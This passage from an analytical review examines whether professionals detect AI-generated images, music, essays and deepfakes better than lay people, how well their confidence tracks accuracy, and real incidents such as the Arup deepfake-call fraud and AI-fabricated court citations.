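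The super-recognisers' advantage was small but real. When the researchers combined the answers of eight super-recognisers in a simulation, accuracy rose significantly. Combining the controls' answers did not help, because they were guessing and pooling guesses does not improve accuracy. In another experiment, untrained super-recognisers caught 41% of fake faces and typical people caught 31%, according to the University of Leeds' *Learning to spot AI generated faces*.

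### Musicians, and groups that nobody has compared

Results for musicians depend on what counts as musical expertise. In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) played listeners pairs of songs, one by a human artist and one that a user of an AI music service had posted online. When listeners picked one song as AI-made, they were right 53% of the time if the songs were paired at random and 66% if they were similar. Similar songs make the remaining differences easier to hear, much as a matching real radiograph helped Wang's radiologists.

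Listeners who had played an instrument for more than ten years had about 3.5 times the odds of answering correctly as those who had played for less than a year. Knowing about AI music services multiplied the odds by about 2.4. Formal musical education did not help, and five to ten years of it seemed to reduce accuracy. This apparent reduction disappeared when the researchers removed years of playing from the analysis, so it probably reflects the overlap between the two measures. The researchers kept only listeners who recognised the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, which may have narrowed the range of listeners by excluding some of the least musical people.

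Another test of music is less encouraging. Chang and Jing (2026), in *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, played 18 short melodies to 71 people with musical training. Some were by a composer, some by an AI system trained on that composer's melodies, and some by the system and then revised by the composer. The listeners identified 45% of the human melodies, where guessing would give 33%, and were close to guessing on the rest. The study had no untrained group for comparison. But its single-line melodies lacked voices and production, which listeners in Figueiredo and colleagues' study most often mentioned as giving the AI away.

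Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on judges, working journalists or voice experts. The visual professionals are the closest group to journalists, but most of them may never have worked in a newsroom. The only evidence on judges is older research on detecting lies, in which people who judge honesty for a living did hardly better than students. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that musicians, phoneticians and audio engineers might be more sensitive to AI voices, but the study tested only ordinary listeners.

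### Why the results differ

The table lists the comparisons from the clearest advantage for expertise to the clearest disadvantage, with approximate values of d′.

| Study | Groups | Scores | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and colleagues, art | Expert artists, professional artists, non-artists | d′ 1.9, 1.4, 0.5 | Expertise helped |
| Hartung and colleagues, kidney tissue | Students with and without histology experience | d′ 1.0, 0.2 | Expertise helped |
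| Figueiredo and colleagues, songs | Over 10 years of playing, under 1 year | Odds of a correct answer 3.5 times higher | Practice helped, formal education did not |
| Velásquez-Salamanca and colleagues, photographs | Visual professionals, other people | d′ 1.2, 0.9 | Small advantage, mostly on real photographs |
| *Too good to be true*, still faces | Super-recognisers, controls | 57%, 51% correct | Small advantage |
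| Ramon and colleagues, face videos | Super-recognisers, other people | No significant difference | No clear effect |
| Tirkkonen and colleagues, smiles | Dentists, students, lay people | d′ 0.9, 2.1, 1.3 | Students best, dentists worst |
| Shapiro and colleagues, vitiligo | Residents, seniors, leading specialists | 8 of 9, 8 of 19 and 0 of 3 caught the fake | Less experienced doctors did better |

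The two studies at the bottom used the fewest fakes. Shapiro and colleagues used one and Tirkkonen and colleagues used three, whereas the studies at the top used eight per person or hundreds in total. With so few fakes, one image that happens to look odd to one group can decide the result. The studies in which experience hurt are therefore weaker evidence than those in which it helped.

Much of the remaining pattern depends on what specialists can check using their knowledge. Painters can check an image against what paint can do, and histology students can check one against how a kidney is built. Dentists know what good teeth look like, but a fake smile with perfect teeth has no dental errors for them to find. Visual professionals know how photographs look, but so do most people with a phone, which may be why the professionals' expertise helped them so little.

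The quality of the fakes also matters. Hartung's generator was trained on at most 15 images, and the AI art came from generators of early 2024, so these fakes had many flaws to find. The AI faces that Dunn and colleagues used had already passed a check for visible flaws, and exceptional people had an advantage of only a few points. The studies also used different materials and people, so comparing them can't prove that better fakes caused the smaller advantage. The students' steady lead in histology is another reason for caution, although neither set of kidney fakes was close to the best a forger could make.

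The vitiligo photograph doesn't fit this account. It contained five flaws that a specialist could check, but the people best qualified to do so all failed to recognize it as a fake. Relevant knowledge is apparently not enough unless something prompts a person to use it.

Studies defined "expert" differently, which may explain some of this. The experts were undergraduates in one study, people with a certain job title in another, and elsewhere people who scored highly on a face-recognition test. Researchers selected only one group, the 13 expert artists, for experience of detecting AI images, and that group did better than the other professional artists. The vitiligo specialists were at the top of their field, but nothing in the study suggests that they had ever practised looking for fakes.

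## Whether experts know how often they are wrong

A reviewer who feels sure that an X-ray is genuine has no reason to ask for the original file or show the image to a colleague, so confident mistakes are the least likely to come to light. In the test of 53 endoscopists by Sodmann and colleagues, the doctors spent significantly longer on images when they reported low confidence, which suggests that doubt makes people look harder. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites research in finance, medicine and education that links overconfidence to seeking less information.

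### Measuring confidence

A well-calibrated person who claims to be 70% sure of each of a hundred answers should get about 70 of them right. Overconfidence is mean stated confidence minus accuracy, so a negative value means underconfidence.

Suppose that two reviewers each judge ten X-rays. Each is 90% sure of six answers and 60% sure of the other four.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
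| Right when 90% sure | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Right when 60% sure | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Mean confidence | 78% | 78% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Overconfidence | +18 points | +18 points |

A and B are equally overconfident, but A's confidence is much more useful. If a hospital sent every answer given with 60% confidence to a second reader, the second reader would see three of A's four mistakes but only one of B's. Kim and colleagues use the term "resolution" for whether higher confidence marks an answer that is more likely to be right.

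The result also depends on what researchers ask. Xue and colleagues distinguish overestimation (expecting a higher score than one gets), overplacement (ranking oneself too high among other people) and overprecision (being too sure of individual answers). A person can show one of these without the others.

### What studies of the public found

*Fooled twice* (Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra, 2021) made overconfidence a standard finding in this field. The researchers showed 210 people, mostly British, 16 ten-second videos each and told them that each video had a 50% chance of being a deepfake. Participants were right 57.6% of the time. After each video, they estimated the probability that they had judged it correctly, on a scale from 50% to 100%. Their estimates averaged about 78%, which was about 20 points too high.

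Their confidence also barely changed with the difficulty of the video. It rose from 74% on the hardest video to 79% on the easiest, while their accuracy rose from 47% to 78%.

At the end, the researchers asked participants how many videos they thought they had got right, and paid 50 pence for an estimate within one of the true number. Participants still overestimated their scores, but by only about a fifth of a standard deviation. The payment may have made them more careful, or people may give more modest estimates when asked about their total.

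The scale probably inflated the 20 points somewhat. Someone who is purely guessing should answer 50%, the lowest value available, so any mistake in using the scale raises the average.

Xue and colleagues measured confidence on a scale from 0% to 100% and found almost no overconfidence on average. In November 2025 they showed 973 American adults 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants expected beforehand to get 62% right, and they got 62.5% right with a mean confidence of 64%. This scale has the opposite fault. Someone guessing between two answers is right half the time, so a confidence of 20% makes no sense as a probability, but people may choose it to mean "no idea" and pull the average down. The two studies therefore don't show that people became better at judging their own accuracy between 2021 and 2025.

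Xue's participants did rank themselves too high, placing themselves on average at about the 63rd percentile of American adults, almost 13 points above where they stood within the sample. Overconfidence averaged near zero but varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. Some of that variation is noise, because 18 videos measure a person's accuracy only roughly, but many participants must have been substantially overconfident or underconfident. Those who were too sure of individual answers were more inclined to call videos human-made and more willing to share them.

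Chen and Goh (2026), in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, asked 195 adults aged 21 to 40 to judge four short videos of public figures, two real and two deepfakes. Participants recognised 79% of the real videos and 72% of the deepfakes, but were about equally confident on both (3.57 and 3.56 on a five-point scale). Chen and Goh also calculated the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence. It was 0.32 for deepfakes and 0.24 for real videos, so they conclude that people are worse calibrated on deepfakes.

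That conclusion is shaky, because each person's error rests on only two videos of each kind, so their accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Someone who is always 75% sure, and right 75% of the time in the long run, would show an average error of about 0.28 just because there are so few videos. When Chen and Goh pooled everyone's answers, the error was nearly the same for deepfakes (0.14) and real videos (0.13). The measure also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. And they compared confidence on real and fake videos, rather than on right and wrong answers.

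The portrait study by Kim and Kim gives a more favourable picture of people's self-knowledge. After judging 20 faces without feedback on those 20, the 1,664 participants rated their own ability to detect AI on a five-point scale. People who rated themselves higher tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.41 among phone users and 0.27 among computer users. Older participants were less accurate and, appropriately, less confident. But a single rating on a five-point scale can't show how far people over- or underestimated their accuracy, or whether they felt less sure of their mistakes.

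In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), lay people judging real and AI-generated images as legal evidence were more accurate when they were more confident. They were right about 30% of the time when they rated their confidence at 2 out of 7, and 82% of the time when they rated it at 7. But confidence and accuracy differed by 20 points on average, so the ratings were useful for ranking answers by how likely they were to be right, but not as probabilities. Participants chose "unsure" on about 5% of trials, and nearly two-thirds of those trials showed a real image.

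For still faces, the review *Is this real?* lists two earlier studies in which participants were overconfident, and Dunn and colleagues also found overconfidence in their test with super-recognisers. Overall, lay people are often too sure of their judgements, though the degree varies with the task and the question, and their confidence usually gives some indication of whether they are right.

### Teachers and lecturers

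The best evidence on a profession comes from *Do teachers spot AI?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), which tested 89 trainee teachers at a German university (average age 25) and later 200 teachers recruited online, mostly from Britain and North America (average age 43). Each person judged four short essays in English on whether a teacher's rapport with students matters more than knowledge of the subject. Secondary-school students in Germany and Switzerland had written two of the essays. ChatGPT had written the other two, one weak and one strong, after being given the marking criteria for those levels.

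The confidence scale ran from 50% ("I guessed") to 100%. The last five rows of the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Trainee teachers | Experienced teachers |
|---|---|---|
| AI essays caught | 45% | 38% |
| Student essays accepted | 54% | 73% |
| Correct overall | 49% | 55% |
| Mean confidence | 77% | 80% |
| Overconfidence | +28 points | +25 points |
| d′ | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| c | +0.1 | +0.5 |

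The experienced teachers were slightly better at the task than the trainees and slightly more confident, so both groups were about equally overconfident. Neither group was more confident when it was right than when it was wrong.

The experienced teachers were confident even when they were wrong. They accepted 89% of the weak AI essays as students' work. Based on the published regression, they were about 84% sure of those judgments, compared with 82% when they correctly accepted a weak student essay. They did much better with the strong essays, catching 64.5% of those by ChatGPT. Fleckenstein and colleagues suggest that experienced teachers are suspicious of very good essays because they know what students can't do, but don't expect anyone to ask an AI system to write badly.

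Experienced teachers were 80% sure and 73% right when judging student essays, and the researchers call this confidence "rather appropriate". But the same teachers were 81% sure and 38% right on AI essays. Anyone who answers "student" most of the time will look well calibrated on student essays and badly calibrated on AI ones.

The comparison between the groups is also rough. The researchers told the trainees that half the essays were by AI, but told the experienced teachers only that some were. Unlike the trainees, the experienced teachers were native speakers of English. Both groups judged the same two ChatGPT essays, so the contrast between weak and strong fakes is based on one essay of each kind.

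In *Can you spot the bot?*, Waltzer, Pilegard and Heyman (2024) found underconfidence rather than overconfidence. In the spring of 2023, they gave 140 American college instructors and 145 undergraduates six pairs of short psychology answers. In each pair, a student had written one answer in an exam and ChatGPT had written the other. Instructors picked out the ChatGPT answer 70% of the time and students 60%. Instructors who taught psychology did no better than those who taught other subjects, and experience with ChatGPT made no difference.

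Before starting, instructors and students both rated their confidence at about 35 on a scale from 0 to 100, and afterwards both underestimated their scores by about 15 percentage points. Instructors' estimates were weakly related to their real scores (a correlation of 0.20), while students' estimates were unrelated to theirs (0.03). Instructors were right on 73% of the pairs they felt confident about and 65% of the others. Rechecking only the answers they doubted would therefore have missed many of their mistakes.

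Some of the disagreement may come from how the researchers asked their questions. Waltzer and colleagues cite an older finding, by Gerd Gigerenzer and others, that people can be overconfident about individual answers and still estimate quite well how many they got right. Waltzer's team also recruited instructors through personal contacts, which may have brought in cautious academics.

Difficulty probably matters too. Xue and colleagues cite an experiment by Don Moore and Paul Healy in which people overestimated their scores on hard quizzes and underestimated them on easy ones. The studies of AI fakes show a similar pattern. People were overconfident by 28 points when they got 49% right, by 25 points at 55%, by 20 at 58% and by 1 at 62%, and they were underconfident by about 15 points when they got 60% to 70% right. The studies used different scales and questions, which could produce some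 of this pattern. If the pattern is real, though, better generators will make people more overconfident unless people lower their estimates of their own accuracy as fast as that accuracy falls.

### Doctors, lawyers and journalists

Tests of doctors offer much less evidence. In Sodmann's study, the 46 endoscopists who had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies reported high confidence in 52% of their answers. The seven less experienced endoscopists did so in 48%, although they were more accurate. This doesn't establish that experience breeds false confidence, because the seven judged only 40 images each, giving 280 answers, and chance could easily produce a four-point gap. The doctors could also rate their confidence only as "high" or "low", so nobody can say how far it exceeded their accuracy.

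The endoscopists were at least less confident about the AI-generated images than about the real ones. Some of the fakes may have seemed odd to them for reasons they could not explain, and a hospital could use that feeling by encouraging doctors to report it.

The four radiologists in Wang's study gave only a yes or no for each chest radiograph, so their confidence can't be compared with their accuracy. Too little confidence can also let a fake through. The radiologists in Mirsky's CT experiment, for example, might have correctly suspected a fake but not said so.

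The test of legal evidence used lay people, who may resemble jurors. None of the studies discussed so far gives confidence figures for judges, lawyers or working journalists.

### Feeling knowledgeable

The idea that expertise breeds false confidence draws heavily on research that did not involve fakes. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning (2015) asked people how much they knew about personal finance, then how familiar they were with a list of financial terms, some of them invented, such as "annualized credit". People who thought they knew more about finance claimed more knowledge of the invented terms, even after the researchers controlled for actual knowledge. Warning people that some terms did not exist did not weaken the link. People also claimed to know more nonexistent places after an easy quiz raised their opinion of their own geographical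 knowledge.

The parallel with AI fakes is suggestive, since in both cases a sense of familiarity makes something unreal seem real. But the experiments measured how ordinary people rated their own knowledge. They did not test finance professionals, who might have noticed more quickly that a term was nonsense, and no participant had to tell an authentic item from an imitation.

Two findings on AI video come closer. In Xue's sample, people who reported more AI literacy and more use of AI tools were more overconfident by all three measures. Part of the link with literacy is built into the measures, however, because the literacy questions covered detecting AI, and people who think highly of their detection skill would score high on both literacy and overconfidence. Chen and Goh suggest that their participants overrated themselves when they recognised the famous person in a video. They cite earlier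 research in which confidence followed accuracy more closely when the faces were unfamiliar. If familiarity has that effect, a specialist looking at a textbook case of a familiar disease might be especially prone to overconfidence.

### Three versions of the claim

People who say that expertise gives false confidence may mean that experts overrate their own verdicts, that they do so more than lay people do, or that others trust an expert's verdict too much. The evidence for these three claims differs a good deal.

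Direct evidence shows that some experts overestimate the accuracy of their verdicts, but this isn't true of experts in general. Fleckenstein's experienced teachers were overconfident by a wide margin on a test with two AI essays. Waltzer's instructors were not, and the doctors were unsure of about half of their answers.

There is very little evidence that experts are more overconfident than lay people. A proper test would give both groups the same fakes and the same confidence scale. The closest study is Waltzer's comparison of instructors with undergraduates, in which both groups started with the same low confidence and the instructors were slightly better at judging how they had done. Among Fleckenstein's teachers, the difference between experienced and trainee staff was small and went the other way. Greater overconfidence is also less likely where specialists are better at spotting fakes,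 because their confidence would have to exceed lay people's by more than their accuracy does. Köbis and colleagues found the most overconfidence among the people who scored worst, though they note that this is partly mechanical, because a low scorer has more room to overestimate. Professional lie-catchers are hardly more accurate than students, but that finding doesn't show how overconfident they are.

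None of these experiments measured whether other people trust an expert's verdict too much. In Fleckenstein's data, where half of the essays were genuine, experienced teachers who decided that a student had written an essay were about 82% sure on average and right 54% of the time. When they decided that an essay was by AI, they were about 76% sure and right 58% of the time. A head teacher who relied on these verdicts and the teachers' confidence in them would learn almost nothing about who wrote the essay.

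If only one essay in ten were by AI and the teachers judged as they did in the test, they would be right about 91% of the time when they attributed an essay to a student, and 82% confidence would be too low. They would still mistake 62% of the AI essays for student work. Someone who accepts mostly genuine work throughout a career will therefore be right nearly every time and have good reason to feel confident, even without any skill at recognising fakes. Colleagues who judge that person by the overall record would have the same reason to trust the verdict.

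An experiment could test whether managers or editors trust a specialist's verdict too much. Researchers could give two groups of them the same verdict on the same document, tell one group it came from a specialist and the other that it came from a lay person, and record how many in each group ask for the original file before acting.

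## Cases in which professionals were fooled

Participants in a reader study can do little except look at the item. People at work can also phone someone, search a database or ask for the original file, and reports of real incidents show whether they did. But these reports cannot show how often fakes succeed, because they mostly describe frauds that somebody discovered.

### Payments approved after a call

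In January 2024, Arup, a British engineering and design firm, lost HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to a scam. An employee in the finance department of its Hong Kong office received an email, apparently from the UK office, about a confidential transaction. According to the University of Hong Kong's *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam* (2024), which draws on police statements, the employee first suspected phishing but dropped the suspicion after joining a video call with people who looked and sounded like colleagues.

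According to police statements in Hong Kong Free Press (2024), the call had several participants, but only the victim was real. One of the fakes posed as the chief financial officer. Business Insider India reports that the fraudsters made the fakes from publicly available video and audio and instructed the employee to send the money to five local bank accounts. The employee made 15 transfers and discovered the fraud about a week later by contacting headquarters.

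The Arup employee was trained to handle payments and was right to suspect the email. The mistake was to treat the video call as a check on the email when the same people had arranged both. Knowing the colleagues' faces probably made matters worse, since a newcomer would have recognised nobody and had less reason to feel reassured. Calling the finance chief on a number from the company directory would have settled the question, however good the fakes were. According to KTVZ, Arup confirmed that the fraudsters used fake voices and images but said that none of its internal systems were compromised.

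The report that the employee dropped their suspicions presumably comes from the employee, who had reason to stress how convincing the call was. Nobody has published a recording, so it is hard to judge whether a more careful viewer would have noticed something wrong.

American prosecutors describe a similar method in a much larger case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) announces an indictment of three people over the theft of about $129 million. According to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), they often emailed accounting departments in the chief executive's name, asking for help with a confidential deal. They then made a phone or video call in which AI imitated the executive's voice and sometimes face. The fake executive referred the employee to a supposed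 lawyer at a major firm, also impersonated by the group, who gave payment instructions. Prosecutors say that one defendant worked from a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". None of the three has been convicted on these charges, and lawyers for one of them deny them.

The second voice would have made the request seem to come from two independent sources. An accountant who knows that large deals involve outside lawyers would find that normal, so some professional knowledge may have helped the fraudsters.

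This indictment also gives a rare hint of how many attempts failed, because it alleges that the group targeted thousands of companies. Heaton (2026), in *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer*, lists four reported losses of roughly $4.6 million to $11.5 million, which average about $6.6 million. If the other victims lost similar amounts, about 20 companies paid, or 1% of the targets at most. The true number of victims may be higher, because the press tends to report the largest losses. The 1% is a rough success rate for the whole scheme. The rate among accountants who took the call could be far higher, because many targets may have ignored the first email and never heard a cloned voice.

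### A job applicant and a foreign minister

KnowBe4, an American company that trains other companies' staff in security awareness, hired a software engineer in 2024 who turned out to be a North Korean operative. Its chief executive explains in *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us* (Sjouwerman, 2024) that the company had interviewed the applicant, run a background check and verified references. The photograph on the application was a stock picture altered with AI, but KnowBe4's *Incident Report Summary* adds that recruiters held four video interviews and confirmed each time that the person matched it.

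Each of these checks relied on something the applicant had supplied. The recruiters compared the face on the screen with a photograph from the same person, so a match proved little. The background check came back clear because the operative had stolen the identity of a real American with a clean record, but it could not show that the applicant was that American. Meeting the applicant in person and checking an identity document would have been a better test. A web search for the photograph might also have found the stock original, unless the photograph had been altered too much.

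Security software on the company's systems triggered an alert. The security team then called the new employee to offer help, found the conversation suspicious, and shared its data with the security firm Mandiant and the FBI. Sjouwerman says that the operative gained no illegal access and that the company lost no data.

Recruiters, whose expertise is in judging candidates, accepted the photograph, and it was the security staff who realised that something was wrong. The AI fake was only one part of the deception. The operative passed the background check with a stolen identity, and might have passed it with an ordinary photograph.

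Ben Cardin, then chair of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, came closer to catching a fake by himself. In September 2024 he received an email from somebody posing as Dmytro Kuleba, who had just stepped down as Ukraine's foreign minister, and agreed to a Zoom call (Stars and Stripes, 2024). The caller looked and sounded like Kuleba but asked sensitive questions, including whether Cardin supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. Cardin ended the call and reported it to the State Department, whose officials told him it was a deepfake, according to GZERO Media's *Ben Cardin’s deepfake debacle*.

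Cardin said in a statement that it became clear "immediately" that the caller was an impostor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cardin Target of Deepfake Impersonating Top Ukraine Official* (2024). But AP's *Sophistication of AI-backed operation targeting senator points to future of deepfake schemes* reports that the Senate's security office told staff in a notice that the attempt stood out for its "technical sophistication and believability". Both accounts could be right if the caller's face was convincing but the questions were not.

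If the questions gave the caller away, subject expertise helped, because someone who had spent years talking to foreign ministers would know what they normally ask and most people would not. But the clue came from the impostor's choice of questions, not from the AI system that generated the face. An impostor who kept to small talk and called again a month later might have got much further. Cardin could also have asked the State Department or the Ukrainian embassy to confirm the invitation before he accepted it.

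### Sources that did not exist

In 2025 several magazines and news sites removed articles by a freelance journalist called Margaux Blanchard, who probably never existed. *Wired and Business Insider remove 'AI-written' freelance articles* (Tobitt, 2025) broke the story in Press Gazette, a British trade publication. One of the articles, a Wired feature about couples who marry in online spaces such as the game Minecraft, quoted several people who do not appear to exist. Wired's editors were experienced, but the feature evidently read to them like a typical Wired story.

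Wired had a suitable check but did not apply it properly, as the title of Tobitt's *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’* indicates. A fact-checker who tried to call the couples would have had trouble finding them.

The editors became suspicious over payment. Blanchard could not supply the details that Wired's payment system required and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. An editor then ran the article through two AI-detection tools, and both rated it as probably human, according to MediaPost's *'Wired' And 'Business Insider' Take Down AI-Generated Articles*. The evidence that an AI system wrote the article is therefore circumstantial, but the evidence that it was fabricated is much stronger, because it relied on a source who does not exist, which discredits the story whoever wrote it.

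The Daily Beast's *Top News Site Deletes Dozens of Articles After AI Scam Probe* reports that Business Insider, which had published two of Blanchard's articles, later deleted at least 34 more under 13 other bylines. The writers may have used AI, but nobody has established that for each article. Still, Business Insider's editors had accepted about 17 other doubtful articles for each of the two that first came to its attention, which suggests how many such items an organisation can hold without knowing it.

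Judges' staff made a similar mistake with case law that same summer. On June 30, 2025, Judge Julien Neals of the federal court in New Jersey issued an opinion allowing shareholders to continue a lawsuit against CorMedix, a drug company. ABA Journal reported that a lawyer for CorMedix wrote to the court on July 22, pointing out misstated case outcomes and invented quotations. The opinion attributed some of the quotations to the defendants, but the cited sources did not contain them, according to Grassley (2025), a letter to Neals from the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Neals withdrew the opinion on July 23.

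In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate removed and replaced an order on a state law about diversity programmes three days after he issued it. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties to the case, misquoted the law and mentioned four individuals who appeared nowhere in the record. The state's lawyers had reported these errors.

The judges later said that a law school intern in New Jersey had used ChatGPT for research, against the judge's policy, and that a law clerk in Mississippi had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with the draft. Both Neals (2025) and Wingate (2025) say that somebody filed an early draft by mistake, before the usual reviews and citation checks. If so, these cases do not show that judges read fake quotations and believed them, because the review that should have caught the errors never took place.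 However, the accounts come from the judges themselves, and a filing mistake is less embarrassing than a careless reading. Wingate had first described the errors as "clerical".

The intern and the clerk were both trained to search a legal database, which would have exposed the false citations. Instead, the losing side found the errors because it had reason to read closely and knew the facts. CorMedix's lawyer could compare the quotations with what the client had said, and Mississippi's lawyers knew who the plaintiffs were. The expertise that helped was knowledge of the particular case. An expert in legal writing without access to the record might have noticed nothing wrong.

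### The bridge in Lancaster

On the night of December 3, 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire in north-west England. A picture then spread on social media that appeared to show serious damage to Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster. Misbar's *Trains Halted After AI-Generated Image Falsely Shows U.K. Bridge Collapse* (2025) reports that Network Rail, which runs Britain's rail infrastructure, learned of the picture at 00:30, stopped trains over the bridge and sent engineers to inspect it. The closure lasted about an hour and a half and delayed 32 passenger and freight services, according to 1News (2025). The picture was probably AI-generated, and the earthquake had caused no reported damage.

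Misbar, a fact-checking site, describes Network Rail as "falling for a hoax". That is harsh, because stopping the trains did not require anyone to believe the picture. Stopping is the better choice whenever the chance that the bridge is damaged, multiplied by the harm expected from running trains over a damaged bridge, is greater than the harm from the delay. If running trains over a damaged bridge would do, on average, 10,000 times as much harm as the delay, the trains should stop at any chance of damage above one in 10,000.

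Even an engineer who was 99% sure that the picture was fake should have stopped the trains, because the earthquake made damage more plausible than on an ordinary night and a delay at half past midnight would affect few people. Lord Hendy, the rail minister, defended the decision in a written answer to Parliament, saying that Network Rail had put safety first and treated the picture like any other unconfirmed report (Parallel Parliament, *Railways*, 2025).

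Closing a line to inspect a bridge is harder to justify if hoaxes become common. A stranger with an image generator can delay dozens of trains at almost no cost, and weekly false reports would be expensive and might lead staff to take real ones less seriously. In this case, the engineers' expertise still worked because they examined the bridge itself, which nobody could have faked. Better skill at spotting AI images might have shortened the closure slightly, but it would have been a poor reason to reopen the line without an inspection.

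Arup's employee faced the same kind of choice, with an unconfirmed message and a possible large loss. Waiting for confirmation had little downside in both cases. On the railway, the established response to doubt was to stop and check, but the finance employee had to decide alone while several apparent superiors watched.

### A real video that police called fake

In March 2021, prosecutors in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, said a woman had sent fake images and videos of girls on her daughter's cheerleading team to their coaches. The material appeared to show the girls naked, drinking or smoking, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Bucks County woman created ‘deepfake’ videos to harass rivals* (2021). The story spread widely as an early example of ordinary people using deepfakes against each other.

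A police officer stated in the criminal complaint that a video of one girl vaping was a deepfake. But Henry Ajder, a deepfake researcher, thought it "very, very unlikely" that the woman could have made a convincing one, and Chris Umé, who had made well-known deepfakes of Tom Cruise, was certain that the video was real, as Futurism recounts. Two months after the announcement, investigators conceded in court that the images might not have been doctored, according to PhillyVoice's *Prosecutor now says mom charged with harassing daughter's teammates did not make* (2021).

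Prosecutors dropped the deepfake accusation but pursued a harassment charge over anonymous text messages. A jury convicted the woman, and the court sentenced her to three years' probation, which she appealed. Gizmodo reports that the videos and images she had sent were real.

Police officers are used to weighing evidence, but the officer was judging how a video had been produced, which takes a different skill, one that Ajder and Umé had. Investigators could also have looked for evidence of the video's origin in the original file, the phone that recorded it and the account that first posted it. Umé's explanation was that the girl was denying that she was in the video. Anyone who appears in an embarrassing recording can now use that defence, and it is more persuasive to people who have read a lot about deepfakes but never examined one.

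The woman later sued the district attorney and the police officers for defamation, claiming that they had known the video was authentic. If that were true, the case would be an example of misconduct and would not show how well police recognise fakes. Newser's *Cheer Mom in 'Deepfake' Scandal Tells Her Side* points out that the false accusation attracted far more attention than its withdrawal.

### A fake that a judge caught

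In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in California, the plaintiffs represented themselves and asked the court in March 2025 to rule in their favour without a trial. Their evidence included two videos that supposedly showed a witness speaking. eDiscovery Today (2025) reports that Judge Victoria Kolakowski suspected that nine of their exhibits had been made or altered with AI. In September she dismissed the case "with prejudice", which means the plaintiffs cannot bring it again.

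Kolakowski noticed that the face in the videos showed little expression and that the footage looped, according to the order as quoted by EDRM. The judge also noticed that the speaker was monotone, did not pause where a person would, and chose odd words, according to Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts*. The mouth movements did not match the speech either. The judge could compare the fakes with another video of the same witness that the plaintiffs had submitted and that appeared to be genuine, as Wang's radiologists could when they looked at pairs.

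She also looked beyond the picture. Practice Source's *What happens when AI deepfakes fool a judge?* mentions problems with the metadata, the information stored in a file about how and when a device created it. EDRM explains that one problem with the plaintiffs' account involved Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for Apple devices. It arrived only with iOS 18 and required at least an iPhone 15 Pro, which did not fit what the plaintiffs had said about the device and its software. More realistic faces do not make such checks harder, although a forger can also falsify metadata.

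The fakes were poor by the standards of 2025. Futurism's *Burden of Spoof* describes a blurry face on which almost nothing but the lips moved, and calls the video an obvious deepfake. The judge's training had prepared her to notice whether a witness's account was consistent, which may have helped her with the odd wording. But anyone could have seen much of what she saw, and the case does not show how well she would do with a better fake. Futurism calls it one of the first documented cases of a deepfake offered to a court as genuine, "or at least one that was caught".

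### Which fakes come to light

Futurism's qualification applies to most of these incidents. Arup's employee discovered the fake only after contacting headquarters, and Wired became suspicious when it could not pay the writer in the normal way. Lawyers whose clients had just lost alerted the two judges. In each case the evidence came from outside the fake, and a fake that nobody has reason to investigate may never be discovered.

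None of these incidents involved a fake medical scan or a forged research figure, possibly because nobody has an obvious reason to complain about one that looks plausible. News reports therefore can't show whether successful attacks in medicine are rare or common but unnoticed. At Reading, Scarfe and colleagues could calculate a detection rate only because they had planted the fake exam scripts themselves.

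Selection also limits what the incidents can show about the value of checking. A phone call would have stopped the Arup payments, a call to the couples in the Minecraft story would probably have stopped the article, and a database search would have revealed the invented quotations. None of these checks depends on spotting flaws in the fake, so each would work just as well against a perfect one. But the reports describe only cases in which skipping the check led to trouble. Finance staff also skip the call before many genuine payments, and editors do not ring every person quoted. Measuring the value of a check would require counting the hours it takes on genuine items as well as the fakes it stops, and no incident report contains those figures.

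## Experiments with training, practice and detection software

A journal referee checking a figure, or an insurer checking a photograph of a dented car, may have no source to call and little evidence beyond the item itself. Researchers have tried to improve such judgments with short lessons and software, and have also studied people who got better through practice.

### A half-hour lesson for intelligence analysts

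Kamali and colleagues tested 32 US government intelligence analysts who come across AI-generated material in their daily work. Each analyst judged 40 images of people, took a 30-minute online lesson and then judged 40 more. The images came from a set of 47 real photographs, each matched with an AI image of a similar scene, and three further AI images.

The lesson used 50 AI images to show typical flaws, including impossible hands, waxy skin, objects that could not work and shadows that did not match the light. It also used seven real images with ordinary faults, such as those caused by file compression, to teach the analysts that a fault does not prove an image is fake.

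The researchers report that accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%. They found a statistically significant gain of 14.2 points on real photographs and a non-significant gain of 4 points on AI images. That would be unusual. In an earlier experiment they cite, lessons raised accuracy on AI faces by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real faces by 5, which suggests that people had partly just become more suspicious.

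However, the published figures point to a smaller gain, mostly on the fake images. The researchers split the images into sets A and B. Half of the analysts saw A before the lesson and B afterwards, and the other half saw them in the opposite order. The 9 points are the rise in accuracy among analysts who began with B, minus the rise among those who began with A. Both groups had the lesson, so the subtraction cancels its effect and leaves twice the difference in difficulty between the two sets.

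To isolate the effect of the lesson, the table compares analysts who judged a set after the lesson with analysts who judged the same set before it. It uses the published regression coefficients, which are rounded, so the results may be off by a point or two.

| | Set A, before and after the lesson | Set B, before and after the lesson | Average gain |
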